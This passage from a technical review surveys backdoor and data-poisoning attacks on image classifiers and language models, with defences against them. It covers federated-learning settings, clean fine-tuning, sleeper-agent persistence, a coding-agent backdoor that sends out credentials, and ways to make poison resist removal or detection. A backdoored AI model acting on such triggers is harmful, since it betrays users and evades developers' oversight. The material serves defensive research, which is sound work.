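In federated learning, many parties train one shared model without handing over their data. A server sends the current model to some of the parties, and each trains a copy on its own data. The server then averages their changes and adds the average to the shared model, which completes one round. A malicious party can plant a backdoor by training its copy on poisoned examples. It can also choose its own learning rate, while the server sets one rate for all the honest parties.

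Lachnit and Karame (2025), in *On Hyperparameters and Backdoor-Resistance in Horizontal Federated Learning*, tested how the honest parties' settings affect such attacks. They simulated 100 parties, ten of them malicious, with ten parties taking part in each round. The parties trained a shared ResNet20, a small image network, on CIFAR-10. After 1,000 rounds of honest training, clean accuracy was 86%. The attackers then took part for 200 rounds, and honest training continued for another 4,000. The honest parties' learning rate fell by 0.1% per round, so it was 37% of its starting value when the attack began.

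The researchers averaged the attack success rate, which they call backdoor accuracy, over the rounds of the attack. They also measured the backdoor's lifespan, the number of rounds from the end of the attack to the last round with a success rate above 50%.

In the baseline attack, the malicious parties poisoned their own data with triggered, mislabelled images. They could vary their learning rate, so the researchers compared the attackers' highest success rate at each learning rate used by the honest parties. Raising the honest parties' rate from 0.05 to 0.5 lowered this maximum by 13.15 percentage points and shortened the backdoor's lifespan by up to 79.8%. A rate of 0.2 also weakened the backdoor considerably, with clean accuracy similar to that at 0.05.

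Other settings had larger effects on the baseline attack. Momentum adds a fading average of earlier gradients to each step, and weight decay penalises large parameters.

| Honest parties' setting | Change | Largest fall in attack success rate | Largest fall in lifespan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 0.05 to 0.5 | 13.15 points | 79.8% |
| Momentum | 0.8 to 0.99 | 22.68 points | 62.75% |
| Epochs per round | 2 to 20 | 70.69 points | 100% |
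| Batch size | 128 to 32 | 36.15 points | 97.05% |
| Weight decay | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 10.40 points | 70% |

More epochs and smaller batches changed clean accuracy by less than one point, whereas higher momentum reduced it by up to 10.84 points. The first two changes gave only the honest parties extra steps in each round. In the code models described earlier, by contrast, smaller batches made backdoors easier to plant, probably in part because the extra steps included poisoned examples.

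The extra steps add overhead, although Lachnit and Karame argue that it is small. With their recommended settings, which include ten epochs per round, the network reached 80% accuracy in 164 rounds, compared with 247 in a run with two epochs per round. The recommended settings therefore required 1,640 epochs of local training per participant slot instead of 494.

### Why the honest parties' rate matters

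Lachnit and Karame explain the effect by treating the honest and malicious parties as two groups. Let α be the malicious share, η the honest learning rate and β × η the malicious one. If each group takes one step per round, then

change in parameters = −η × [(1 − α) × g_honest + α × β × g_malicious]

where g_honest and g_malicious are the two groups' gradients. If these are equally large and point in opposite directions, the attackers prevail when α × β is greater than 1 − α. With 10% malicious parties, β has to exceed 9. Attackers who keep their own rate fixed therefore lose influence when the honest parties raise theirs.

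However, the server announces the honest settings to all parties, so attackers can raise their rate in proportion. The factor η then multiplies both gradients and does not affect which group prevails. The formula alone cannot explain why a higher honest rate also limits attackers who adapt.

Lachnit and Karame suggest that large steps also act as regularisation, which makes the network less likely to fit the backdoor. They simulated the two groups on a very small network and found that a higher honest rate increased the attackers' loss. Raising β helped the attackers only up to a point. In the full experiments, a very high malicious rate sometimes left the shared model no better than guessing, which would not help an attacker who wants to stay hidden.

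### Stronger attacks

The researchers also tested four more sophisticated attacks. A3FL adjusts its trigger to the expected movement of the shared model, and raising the honest rate from 0.05 to 0.5 lowered its maximum success rate by only 4 points. The same increase lowered the maximum for the other three (Chameleon, DarkFed and FCBA) by 32 to 52 points. Lifespan fell by 87% for A3FL and by at least 97% for the others. A lifespan of zero may mean that the success rate never passed 50%, rather than that honest training erased the backdoor quickly.

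Some published attacks may look durable because the honest parties trained slowly. In the original A3FL experiments, the honest learning rate dropped sharply to 0.002 when the attack began. When Lachnit and Karame used a constant 0.02, the attack's lifespan fell by up to 79%, though clean accuracy also fell by up to 9.7%.

The recommended settings combine a starting learning rate of 0.15 with ten epochs and batches of 32. Against an A3FL attacker who adapted to these settings, they cut the backdoor's lifespan from 1,000 rounds, the whole observation period, to 14. Clean accuracy fell by 2.9 percentage points. The backdoor's success rate was still about 85% during the attack, so the settings mainly helped after the attackers had left.

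An attack called IBA was an exception. Whatever learning rate the honest participants used, the attackers could find a rate of their own that gave the backdoor a lifespan of 4,000 rounds, the longest the experiment could measure. IBA generates a separate trigger for each image, and such a trigger may fool even a network with no backdoor. All these experiments used image classifiers. High learning rates can also reduce clean accuracy on harder tasks. On TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes, raising the rate from 0.05 to 0.5 reduced it by up to 20.8 points.

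### Clean fine-tuning as a remedy

A developer who suspects a backdoor can fine-tune the finished model on trusted data. In *Systematic Evaluation of Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks on Image Classifiers*, Truong, Jones and colleagues (2020) tested this on three pretrained image networks. They trained each network on poisoned photographs, then fine-tuned it for a few epochs on a clean set about a quarter as large.

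Fine-tuning on clean data cut the attack success rate of a black square on flower photographs from 75% to 8% in ResNet-50, and that of a wave pattern on CIFAR-10 from 90% to 6%. Clean accuracy hardly changed. The largest remaining success rate in the main comparison was 18%, for the black square in NasNet. In a separate test, clean fine-tuning sometimes failed against highly visible triggers that covered the whole image.

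Truong and colleagues used a learning rate of only 0.00001 with Adam for at least some of their ResNet-50 models, so these results do not show that removal needs a high learning rate.

*Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models by Layerwise Weight Poisoning* (2021) credits Kurita and colleagues with finding in 2020 that fine-tuning a language model at a higher learning rate can erase a backdoor. It reports that two kinds of backdoor in BERT worked at a rate of 0.00002 but succeeded less than half the time at 0.00007, which is above the normal range of 0.00002 to 0.00005. A third kind, designed to be harder to erase, survived until the rate was too high for the model to learn its new task properly.

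*Fine-Tuning Is All You Need to Mitigate Backdoor Attacks* (2022) proposed a defence that varies the learning rate during fine-tuning. High rates are meant to make the model forget the trigger, and low rates to preserve its accuracy.

*On the Permanence of Backdoors in Evolving Models* (2022) proves that enough clean fine-tuning removes a backdoor from simple models whose loss is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards in every direction. Training then returns to a single minimum, and does so fastest when the learning rate starts high. The earlier two-parameter classifier doesn't meet this condition, and deep networks generally don't either.

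### Removing behaviour from a large language model

In 2026, researchers compared learning rates in a Qwen language model with 235 billion parameters. In one task, they used a prompt instructing the model to mention elephants if a flag was 0 and cats otherwise. They fine-tuned the model only on prompts with the flag at 0, using answers that mentioned elephants, as the model's own answers to those prompts already did. They wanted to know whether it would also start mentioning elephants when the flag was 1. Like a trigger that is absent from clean data, that flag value never appeared in the training data.

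Other tasks concerned the language or formality of the answer. The researchers used LoRA and Adam with learning rates from 0.00003 to 0.001, and counted the steps until the unwanted behaviour appeared in only half of the test answers.

If only the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps mattered, a behaviour that takes 100 steps to remove at one rate would take 1,000 steps at a tenth of that rate. In these experiments, rates 6 to 30 times lower did not remove the behaviour even after 4 to 56 times as many steps as this rule predicts. In some tasks, the number of steps needed varied by almost a factor of four between repeated runs, so chance could explain the smallest departures from the rule but not the largest.

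These behaviours did not come from a small amount of poison. In most tasks, the model was following instructions, an ability its ordinary training had strongly reinforced. The results show that the learning rate can affect removal, but not that a high rate would remove a backdoor planted by a few hundred poisoned documents.

In many of the tasks, high rates also damaged other abilities, such as solving olympiad problems and following instructions. Further training on a small number of good answers, such as 40, often restored most of the lost performance, with little change in the unwanted behaviour that the researchers had removed. They infer that the high rate had suppressed these abilities rather than erased them. The unwanted behaviour might also have been only suppressed.

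### Why learning rate times steps is not enough

When steps are very small, the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps can summarise training well. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, use an approximation that matches the earlier formula for the change in poison loss when all the training data are clean. Each step changes the backdoor loss by about −η × (P · C), where P and C are again the gradients on the poisoned and clean examples, so a negative dot product weakens the backdoor. Ten steps at a rate of 0.001 would have the same effect as one step at 0.01 if both gradients stayed constant, but they change as the parameters move.

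The product of learning rate and number of steps can be misleading, partly because the clean gradient shrinks as the model fits the clean data. Under SGD, later steps then barely change the parameters, so a backdoor can survive thousands of them, even though each step still adds the same amount to the product.

Random differences between batches also matter. Suppose that the clean data do not favour any value of one parameter, but each batch gives it a gradient of either +1 or −1 at random. After T steps, its typical distance from the starting point is η × √T:

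| Learning rate | Steps | Rate × steps | Typical distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1,000 | 10 | 0.32 |
| 0.001 | 10,000 | 10 | 0.10 |
| 0.001 | 100,000 | 100 | 0.32 |

The lower rate needs 100 times as many steps, not ten, to move the parameter as far. If a behaviour depends on that parameter staying near its old value, the higher rate disrupts it much sooner. In general, a rate N times lower needs N² times as many steps, which is N times more than the product of rate and steps predicts. For the rates in the Qwen experiments, this extra factor is 6 to 30, similar to many of the observed gaps but smaller than the largest. Random movement also wouldn't explain why the model often switched consistently to the desired behaviour.

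Large steps can also have effects that small steps never produce. Suppose the clean loss along one direction is 15 × x², where x is the distance from the minimum. The gradient is 30 × x, so each step of gradient descent multiplies x by 1 − 30 × η, where η is the learning rate. At a rate of 0.01, the factor is 0.7 and x shrinks towards zero. At 0.1, the factor is −2, so x changes sign and doubles in size at every step until the model leaves this narrow valley in the loss. More steps at the lower rate only bring the model closer to the bottom. If a backdoor depends on parameters in such a valley, a high rate could remove it while a low rate preserves it. None of these removal experiments tested this explanation directly.

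Failing to remove a backdoor at one learning rate is weak evidence that clean training cannot remove it. Researchers need to test several rates and measure how each affects the model's other abilities.

### Backdoors that survive or return

Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents: Training Deceptive LLMs that Persist Through Safety Training* (2024) reported that some backdoors survived fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, which finds inputs that cause bad behaviour and trains the model to avoid it. The backdoors persisted most in the largest models. Adversarial training sometimes taught models to recognise their triggers more precisely, which hid the backdoor instead of removing it.

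Later experiments had different results. *Political sycophancy as a model organism of scheming* describes a model whose political answers depended on the user's views, much like a backdoor. With a high enough learning rate, fine-tuning on cases where the model already behaved well greatly reduced the unwanted behaviour, with little loss of ability. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* repeated Anthropic's basic set-up with Llama models of 8 and 70 billion parameters. Whether training removed the backdoor depended on several factors, including the model and the optimiser used to plant it. The learning rate during removal may therefore explain only part of the disagreement.

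Zhan and colleagues studied models that fix software problems. A trigger in a code comment made the model send secret credentials to an attacker. After 3,000 steps of fine-tuning on clean data, the attack success rate fell from 100% to 8%, 20% and 7% in models with 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters. Reinforcement learning on ordinary programming tasks then left the rates almost unchanged, at 7%, 20% and 8%.

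An attacker who supplies the whole model can prepare it to resist clean training. Zhan and colleagues adjusted a backdoored model so that, by their approximation, clean training steps would at first strengthen the backdoor instead of weakening it. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the backdoor's success rate after clean fine-tuning was 74% with this adjustment and 20% without it. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) similarly found that clean fine-tuning almost completely removed simple backdoors from two models of 1 and 1.5 billion parameters, but that backdoors designed to match the clean gradients persisted. An attacker who only contributes poisoned examples has less control over how the finished model will respond to later training.

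Training on one known backdoor can also help to remove another. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) planted a second, known backdoor in models that already had one, which erased about 56% of the original backdoors. Training the models to ignore the second trigger then removed almost all of the rest. However, the researchers still found traces of the original trigger in one such model's internal representations.

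Such traces may allow a backdoor to return. Min, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, found that image models that passed ordinary backdoor tests after treatment quickly regained the backdoor when retrained on a few poisoned examples. Models that had never had a backdoor did not learn it from the same retraining. The treated models' parameters were still close enough to those of the backdoored model that moving them part of the way back restored some of the attack's success.

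Fine-tuning on real triggered images with correct labels gave much more lasting protection, but it requires knowing the trigger. Min and colleagues therefore designed a defence that estimates the trigger and pushes the parameters further from the backdoored model. On CIFAR-10, this defence kept the average attack success rate below 5% after the same retraining, but lowered clean accuracy by about two points. A high learning rate might also help by moving the parameters further, but they did not test this.

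## Can defenders find poison by how fast it is learned?

Defenders can often pick out poisoned images because a network learns them unusually fast. This approach fails when the network learns the poison late or at an ordinary pace, so some newer methods compare each example's whole loss trajectory with those of known clean examples. There is much less evidence for language models. A language model may also see each poisoned document only once in pretraining, so there is no trajectory to compare.

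### Anti-Backdoor Learning

Li and colleagues based Anti-Backdoor Learning on the loss curves of the nine image attacks mentioned earlier. The network learned the poison first in all nine. With 10% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, the average loss on poisoned images was almost zero after two epochs under six of the attacks. It fell more slowly under the SIG wave pattern and two attacks that target the network's internal features.

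A defender cannot plot these curves because they don't know which images are poisoned. Discarding every image with a low loss after a few epochs would miss some poisoned images, because their loss is still high even though the average is low, and several attacks succeed with only 50 or 100 poisoned images. If training continues for longer, many clean images also reach a low loss.

The defence therefore changes the loss for the first 20 epochs to keep the two groups apart. If ℓ is the ordinary loss on an example and γ is a threshold, training minimises

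sign(ℓ − γ) × ℓ

The sign is +1 when the loss ℓ is above γ and −1 when it is below, so training lowers a high loss but pushes a low one back up. With γ = 0.5, the loss on clean images hovers around 0.5 instead of approaching zero. Li and colleagues explain that the loss on poisoned images falls too fast for the threshold to keep it near γ.

As written, the formula also pushes the loss of poisoned images back up, so this explanation is incomplete. Averaging might explain the rest. If a program applied the rule to the average loss of a batch, three poisoned images with a loss of 0.01 and 29 clean ones with a loss of 0.55 would average about 0.5, and the poisoned images could stay far below the threshold.

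After 20 epochs, the program ranks all the images by loss and isolates the 1% with the lowest loss, which is 500 images in CIFAR-10. Li and colleagues measured what share of the isolated images were poisoned under a BadNets attack. With the ordinary loss, the share was 26% on CIFAR-10, 89% on GTSRB (a set of traffic signs) and 21% on a subset of ImageNet. With γ = 0.5, it was 100% on all three.

The network then trains normally on all the data for 60 epochs to recover its accuracy. In the last 20 epochs, at a learning rate of 0.0001, training minimises

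average loss on the other images − average loss on the isolated images

The minus sign makes training raise the loss on the isolated images. This is called gradient ascent, and it weakens the link between the trigger and the attacker's label.

The other 49,500 images still include 4,500 poisoned ones, which push the model in the opposite direction. But the two groups are averaged separately, so each isolated image has 99 times the weight of any other image. Poison makes up all of the isolated group and only 9% of the other, so unlearning can outweigh the effect of the remaining poison. Removing the 500 isolated images and retraining left the attack success rate at 100%, whereas gradient ascent on them reduced it to 3%.

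| Dataset | Attacks tested | Average attack success rate, before and after | Average clean accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 97.7%, 7.7% | 83.6%, 84.8% |
| GTSRB | 5 | 99.4%, 7.3% | 96.8%, 95.3% |
| ImageNet subset | 4 | 99.6%, 6.0% | 85.5%, 86.9% |

The comparison somewhat favours the defence because the defended networks trained with data augmentation during the middle 60 epochs, while the undefended ones had none. Augmentation usually improves accuracy and can damage triggers. When the data contained no poison, the defence reduced accuracy by 0.7 to 1.6 points.

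The defence only partly stopped some attacks. One that combines features of existing classes still succeeded 30% of the time on CIFAR-10, and Blended succeeded 16% to 25% of the time across the three datasets. Li and colleagues suspect that patterns covering the whole image are harder to isolate because they resemble natural flaws in photographs. In a stress test with 70% poison, the defence still worked against BadNets, but two other attacks succeeded more than 60% of the time.

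### False positives

The share of poison in the data strongly affects how useful a ranking by loss is. Suppose a defender trains on 10,000 images for three epochs, ranks them by loss and flags every image below 0.1. Suppose this flags 90% of the poisoned images and 2% of the clean ones, such as plain pictures of aeroplanes against a blue sky.

| Poisoned images in the data | Poisoned images flagged | Clean images flagged | Poisoned share of flagged images |
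|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 900 | 180 | 83% |
| 100 | 90 | 198 | 31% |
| 10 | 9 | 200 | 4% |

Real results would probably decline faster, because a network learns rarer poison more slowly, so fewer than 90% of the poisoned images would be below the line.

The harm from false positives depends on what the defender does with the flagged images. Discarding 200 clean images out of 10,000 does little harm. Gradient ascent on them is riskier because it would train the network to misclassify ordinary images. A defender who discards the flagged images needs to catch nearly all the poison, while one who uses gradient ascent can miss most of it but needs few false positives.

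The ranking can also fail completely, as in the BackdoorBench test described earlier, where the 500 images with the lowest loss were all clean.

### Decoupling the stages of training

Ying and Wu (2023), in *DLP*, tried to improve on Anti-Backdoor Learning by filtering out both likely poison and likely clean images. DLP stands for decoupled learning process. It starts with ten epochs of ordinary training and then calculates the entropy of the network's prediction for each image:

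H = −(p₁ × log₂ p₁ + p₂ × log₂ p₂ + …)

Here p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities the network gives each class. With ten classes, H is 0 for a certain prediction and about 3.3 when all classes are equally likely. The program treats the 1% of images with the lowest entropy as poisoned and the 1% with the highest entropy in each class as clean.

The network unlearns the supposed poison by gradient ascent for 20 epochs. The program then removes the labels from all the images except the supposedly clean ones, and the network continues with semi-supervised learning, which combines a few labelled examples with many unlabelled ones. Any poisoned images left among the unlabelled ones can no longer teach the network the attacker's label. The results for BadNets on CIFAR-10, with 10% poison, show what each stage does:

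| Stage completed | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 75.5% | 99.96% |
| Unlearning | 61.2% | 0.08% |
| Semi-supervised learning | 93.1% | 0.24% |

Unlearning weakened the backdoor but also reduced performance on the main task, which the last stage restored. The defence was less effective when it filtered only 0.1% of the images (50 images), leaving the attack with a final success rate of 34%.

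DLP depends even more than Anti-Backdoor Learning on the network learning the poison early. If the network learned the poison late, its predictions for poisoned images would be uncertain, and DLP might choose those images as trusted clean examples. Ying and Wu tested poisoning rates of 10% and above, and they acknowledge that DLP hardly works against attacks with several target labels.

A low loss can also be a sign of clean data. In *Backdoor Defense via Decoupling the Training Process*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2022) first trained a network's features without labels, so that pictures of similar objects had similar representations. They then froze the features and trained only the final layers on the labels. A picture of a car with a trigger still had a representation similar to those of other cars, so the false label "frog" gave it a high loss. They kept the labels for the half of the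 data with the lowest loss and used the rest without labels.

This reduced the success rate of BadNets on CIFAR-10 from 100% to 1%, while accuracy fell from 94.9% to 92.4%. With features trained on labels instead, the attack succeeded 100% of the time despite the later stages. So the same loss ranking can have opposite meanings, depending on how the network learned its features.

*Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* describes a more recent defence that works without ranking. It adds a small branch that runs from the input straight to the classifier. Early in training, this branch learns the backdoor more strongly than the main network does, and additional loss terms then increase the difference between the two. After training, the developer deletes the branch. The method still relies on early learning. According to the study, the main network may learn a complex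 trigger if the branch does not learn it soon enough.

### Comparing whole loss trajectories

*Protecting against simultaneous data poisoning attacks* (Alex, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2024) plotted loss curves for seven attacks on CIFAR-10. The network learned some attacks faster than the clean data and others more slowly. The amount of poison could also reverse the order. Images blended with random noise were harder to learn than clean images when rare, but easier when there were enough of them.

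Their defence, BaDLoss, therefore looks for any unusual trajectory, fast or slow. It needs a small set of images that the defender knows to be clean, and works as follows:

1. Add 250 known clean images to the training data and train for 30 epochs.
2. Record the loss on every image after each epoch, which gives each image a list of 30 numbers. Leave out epochs in which the average loss jumps to more than twice its recent level.
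3. For each image, find the 50 known clean images with the closest trajectories and average the distances to them.
4. Discard the 40% of images with the largest average distance, and train a new network on the rest.

The distance between two trajectories is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their losses. Suppose that a typical clean image has losses of 2.0, 1.2 and 0.6 over three epochs:

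| Image | Losses in three epochs | Distance from the typical clean image |
|---|---|---|
| Another clean image | 1.9, 1.3, 0.5 | 0.17 |
| Poison that the network learns fast | 0.3, 0.05, 0.01 | 2.14 |
| Poison that the network learns slowly | 2.5, 2.4, 2.2 | 2.06 |

A ranking by low loss would put the slowly learned poison last, but both poisoned images are far from the clean trajectory.

Alex and colleagues also tested BaDLoss against all seven attacks at once in the same dataset. A dataset from the web could contain poison from several attackers, but many defences assume there is only one. Each attack poisoned between 25 and 1,500 images in CIFAR-10, and together they poisoned about 8% of the dataset. The researchers also combined six of the attacks on GTSRB, where they poisoned about 10% of the data.

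| Defence | CIFAR-10: average attack success rate | CIFAR-10: clean accuracy | GTSRB: average attack success rate | GTSRB: clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.1% | 91.8% | 89.2% | 97.1% |
| Removing the 15% of images with the lowest loss | 63.9% | 90.7% | 86.2% | 97.1% |
| BaDLoss | 8.0% | 88.4% | 10.3% | 94.8% |

The middle row is a modified version of Anti-Backdoor Learning. The researchers found its gradient ascent unstable, so they removed images and retrained instead. The row therefore tests ranking by low loss, but not the full defence. BaDLoss removed far more images, 40%, and a low-loss filter might have done better if it had removed as many.

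Some attacks still worked against BaDLoss. The wave pattern succeeded 34% of the time on CIFAR-10, and an attack that hides its trigger in an image's frequencies succeeded 49% of the time on GTSRB. BaDLoss also did worse on GTSRB when the data contained only one attack at a time, and the attacks then succeeded 33% of the time on average.

Besides needing 250 trusted images, the defence discards many clean ones. Discarding 40% of CIFAR-10 removes 20,000 images, of which at most 4,000 can be poisoned, so at least 16,000 clean images are lost, or about a third of all the clean data. When only one attack was present, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 91.9% to 85.1% on average. Alex and colleagues warn that the losses may fall mainly on rare classes, whose trajectories are less stable.

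### Detection during CLIP training

CLIP models learn from pairs of images and captions. They convert each image and caption into a list of numbers, and training makes the lists for matching pairs more similar. *CleanCLIP* (Bansal, Singhi and colleagues, 2023) poisoned this training by adding a trigger to some images and replacing their captions with ones about bananas. With 75 poisoned pairs among 3 million, the attack succeeded 95% of the time when the trigger was a patch.

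The similarity between image and caption rose much faster for poisoned pairs than for clean ones. The researchers therefore tried to detect poison by selecting the 10% of pairs with the highest similarity at a given epoch. They used 1.5 million pairs, of which 75, 300 or 1,000 contained a blended trigger. No single epoch worked well in all three cases. Later epochs suited 75 poisoned pairs but not 1,000, and in one run the number of detections dropped suddenly at epoch 50.

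The selection contained 150,000 pairs, a tenth of the 1.5 million. Even if it had included all 75 poisoned pairs, only one in 2,000 of the selected pairs would have been poisoned.

In a stricter test, Bansal and colleagues selected only the 5,000 most similar pairs at epoch 8. These included 368 of the 1,000 poisoned pairs, about 110 times as many as a random selection would contain. They then trained the model to unlearn the selected pairs, but the attack still succeeded 98.5% of the time. Most of the selected pairs were clean, and the 632 poisoned pairs left in the data were enough to maintain the backdoor.

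### Looking for isolated gradients

Loss is even less useful for finding targeted poison. *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman, 2022) studied attacks whose poisoned images have gradients similar to that of the target image with the wrong label. When a network was trained from scratch, only about 8% of the poisoned images were responsible for the attack's success. Dropping the images with the highest loss or lowest confidence removed many clean images and missed most of that 8%.

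The effective images did have unusual gradients. During training, each one moved away from its own class towards the target by a different route, so its gradient was unlike those of clean images or other effective images. The researchers' defence, EPIC, removes images whose gradients are isolated in this way.

After a warm-up of 10 to 30 epochs, EPIC chooses a set of central images in each class so that every image's gradient is close to that of a central image. It then assigns each image to the nearest central one and drops any central image that has no others assigned to it. For example, if five images have gradients of 1.0, 1.1, 1.15, 1.2 and 5.0 and EPIC chooses two centres, one will be near 1.1 and the other will be 5.0. EPIC drops the image at 5.0 because no others are assigned to it. Real gradients have many dimensions, and EPIC uses only the gradients with respect to the input to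 the last layer. It repeats the process every few epochs.

On CIFAR-10 with 1% poison, an attack called Gradient Matching succeeded 45% of the time after 200 epochs without a defence. The number of central images determined how much accuracy the protection cost:

| Central images, as a share of the data | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 45% | 95.0% | 1 h 18 min |
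| 10% | 2.3% | 92.5% | 1 h 50 min |
| 20% | 1.0% | 89.7% | 1 h 35 min |
| 30% | 0.7% | 87.1% | 1 h 28 min |

EPIC and Anti-Backdoor Learning rely on nearly opposite signs of poisoning. The poisoned images in an ordinary backdoor attack tend to have similar gradients, so they might form a cluster that EPIC would keep. EPIC's only backdoor test used Sleeper Agent, an attack whose trigger does not appear in the training images. EPIC reduced the attack's success rate from 79% to 12%, but accuracy fell by six percentage points.

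### Attacks that imitate clean learning speed

An attacker who knows about these defences could try to make the network learn the poison at about the same pace as clean examples. The two-parameter classifier from earlier shows that this is possible in principle. In that classifier, p is the share of poisoned examples and a is the strength of the trigger. If p × a² = 2 and p is small, the loss on poisoned examples stays almost equal to the loss on clean ones throughout training, so comparing loss trajectories could not separate them.

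But the match depends on how much other data the victim uses, which an attacker who posts examples online usually doesn't know. With 1% poison, the match requires a trigger of size 14. If the victim then doubles the dataset by adding clean data, the poison's share halves and p × a² falls to 1. At a learning rate of 0.1, the loss after ten steps is then about 0.27 on poisoned examples and 0.06 on clean ones.

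In real data, some clean images are much harder to learn than others, so the attacker only has to keep the poison's learning speed within the range of clean images. However, that range depends on the victim's network, learning rate and augmentation, which the attacker would have to guess or reproduce with a substitute model. Slowing the poison down by weakening the trigger or using fewer poisoned examples can also make the backdoor fail.

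Two tests suggest that poisoned examples are hard to disguise as clean ones. *Backdoor Defense via Adaptively Splitting Poisoned Dataset* (2023) tests its own defence, which separates examples by how much their loss falls, against a trigger optimised on a clean model to make poisoned and clean examples show similar falls. The attack succeeded 99.8% of the time without the defence and 1.4% with it. Huang and colleagues designed a trigger to defeat their label-free features, but their defence cut its success rate from 99.7% to 1.0%. They think the trigger lost its effect because the victim's network started from different random parameters.

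In both cases, the people who built the defence also designed the attack, and a determined attacker might do better. Alex and colleagues expect BaDLoss to struggle if an attacker can match the clean trajectories. Yang and colleagues say that evading EPIC would require poisoned images whose gradients stay similar to each other throughout training, which would take prohibitive computation and might weaken the attack.

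### Language models

Several defences from 2025 and 2026 use information from a language model's training, but they mostly rely on gradients, influence or internal representations instead of learning speed. This may be sensible for fine-tuning, where models often learn word triggers after they learn the task. In those cases, a filter that selects examples with low early loss would select clean ones.

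*GradSentry* (2026) calculates a separate gradient for each fine-tuning example and measures how evenly the gradient's strength is spread across directions. Poisoned examples had more evenly spread gradients than clean ones, and removing the poisoned examples preserved the model's performance on its task. Per-example gradients can take a lot of memory, and the study covers only supervised fine-tuning.

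The closest parallel to Anti-Backdoor Learning is *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026), which protects models that summarise text. It ranks training examples by their influence on the model, then uses gradient ascent to unlearn the suspicious ones. In a test where 10% of the data was poison meant to bias summaries, the top tenth of the ranking contained 61% of the poisoned examples. That tenth was the same size as the poisoned set, so about 39% of it was clean.

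Other methods check a model or a training run without identifying individual examples. In *CANARY*, Parekh (2026) compared the internal representations of two saved versions of a model and could tell whether 1% of the fine-tuning data was harmful. *PoTS* (2025) lets an auditor verify each update made by a company that trains a model for someone else. It detected poison in most of the models tested once 10% of the examples in a training step were poisoned.

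### 250 documents among billions of tokens

Detection is harder in pretraining, because a model may train on each document only once. Defenders can record the loss at that moment, but a single loss value does not show how fast the model learns the document. Bansal and colleagues found no reliable epoch for detection even though their model trained on every pair 64 times.

A developer could record loss trajectories by saving the model at intervals and measuring the loss on all the data each time. Calculating the loss takes roughly a third as much computation as training on the same text, so the 30 measurements that BaDLoss uses would take about ten times as much computation as the original training run. A smaller model would need less computation, and 250 documents planted the same backdoor in models of very different sizes. But a small model might not learn the poison and the clean text in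 the same order as a large one.

There would be many false positives. The 13-billion-parameter model in Souly and colleagues' experiments was trained on 260 billion tokens, or 260 million documents if they average 1,000 tokens each. A filter that flagged 1% of these would flag 2.6 million documents, and even if it caught all 250 poisoned ones, only about one in 10,000 flagged documents would be poisoned. Gradient ascent on the flagged documents would mostly make the model unlearn ordinary text. For half of the flagged documents to be poisoned, the filter could wrongly flag only about one clean document in a million.

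Discarding the flagged documents is more realistic, because losing 1% of the text would probably do little harm. The filter would not have to find all the poison either. The attack failed with 100 documents, so removing 150 of the 250 should have been enough to stop it. An attacker who expected this could plant more documents, but that would at least make the attack harder.

The backdoor in those experiments might be easy to find without measuring how fast it is learned. Its documents contained hundreds of random tokens, which no model can learn to predict, so their loss would stay far above that of normal text. A backdoor that makes the model switch to fluent German would not stand out this way.

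A developer could also check whether the model gets better at predicting similar documents as training proceeds. If many documents contain the same trigger and behaviour, the model should predict the later ones better than the earlier ones, even though it sees each only once. To find such a group among millions of ordinary repeated phrases, the developer would need a way to tell which documents belong together. PoTS's 10% threshold would not help with scattered poison, because a large pretraining batch would rarely contain more than one of the 250 poisoned documents.

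## Can the influence of each training example be limited?

A developer can limit how much each training example changes a model, even without knowing which examples are poisoned. The usual method, gradient clipping, works well against a single poisoned example but less well as the number grows. Mathematical guarantees against poisoning exist, but so far they are useful only for small models.

### Clipping and noise

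Differentially private SGD (DP-SGD) changes the ordinary SGD step in two ways. It clips each example's gradient, which means shortening any gradient longer than a limit C to length C, and it adds random noise:

clipped gradient = g × min(1, C / length of g)

θ(new) = θ(old) − η × (sum of clipped gradients + noise) / B

Here B is the batch size. The noise for each parameter is a random number with mean zero and standard deviation σ × C, where σ is the noise multiplier.

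Researchers designed DP-SGD to protect the privacy of people in the training data. A training method is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets that differ in one example and any set S of possible models,

P(first dataset gives a model in S) ≤ e^ε × P(second dataset gives a model in S) + δ

Razmi, Lou and Xiong (2023), in *Does Differential Privacy Prevent Backdoor Attacks in Practice?*, explain how this property limits poisoning. If the datasets differ in k examples, k × ε replaces ε. Suppose that δ is zero and that training on clean data produces a model with a certain flaw 1% of the time. With ε = 0.5, one poisoned example can raise this to at most 1.6%, and five can raise it to at most 12%. With ten, the limit is above 100%, so it guarantees nothing.

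### How far can poison move the parameters?

Each time a poisoned example appears in a batch, it moves the parameters by at most η × C / B. In T steps, training passes through a dataset of n examples T × B / n times. The direct effect of k poisoned examples is therefore at most

η × C × k × T / n

With a learning rate of 0.1, C = 1, 5,000 steps and 50 poisoned examples among 50,000, this is 0.5. Doubling the learning rate or the number of steps doubles it.

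There is also an indirect effect, because clean examples have different gradients once the poison has moved the parameters. Suppose that moving the parameters by a distance d changes the average clean gradient by at most L × d. If every batch has the same share of poison, the distance from a run in which the poisoned examples have no effect is at most

(C × k / (n × L)) × ((1 + η × L)^T − 1)

With L = 0.01, this limit is about 15 for the same run. Doubling either the learning rate or the number of steps raises it to about 2,200. The actual distance can be much smaller, since clean gradients may pull the parameters back, but a guarantee must cover the worst case.

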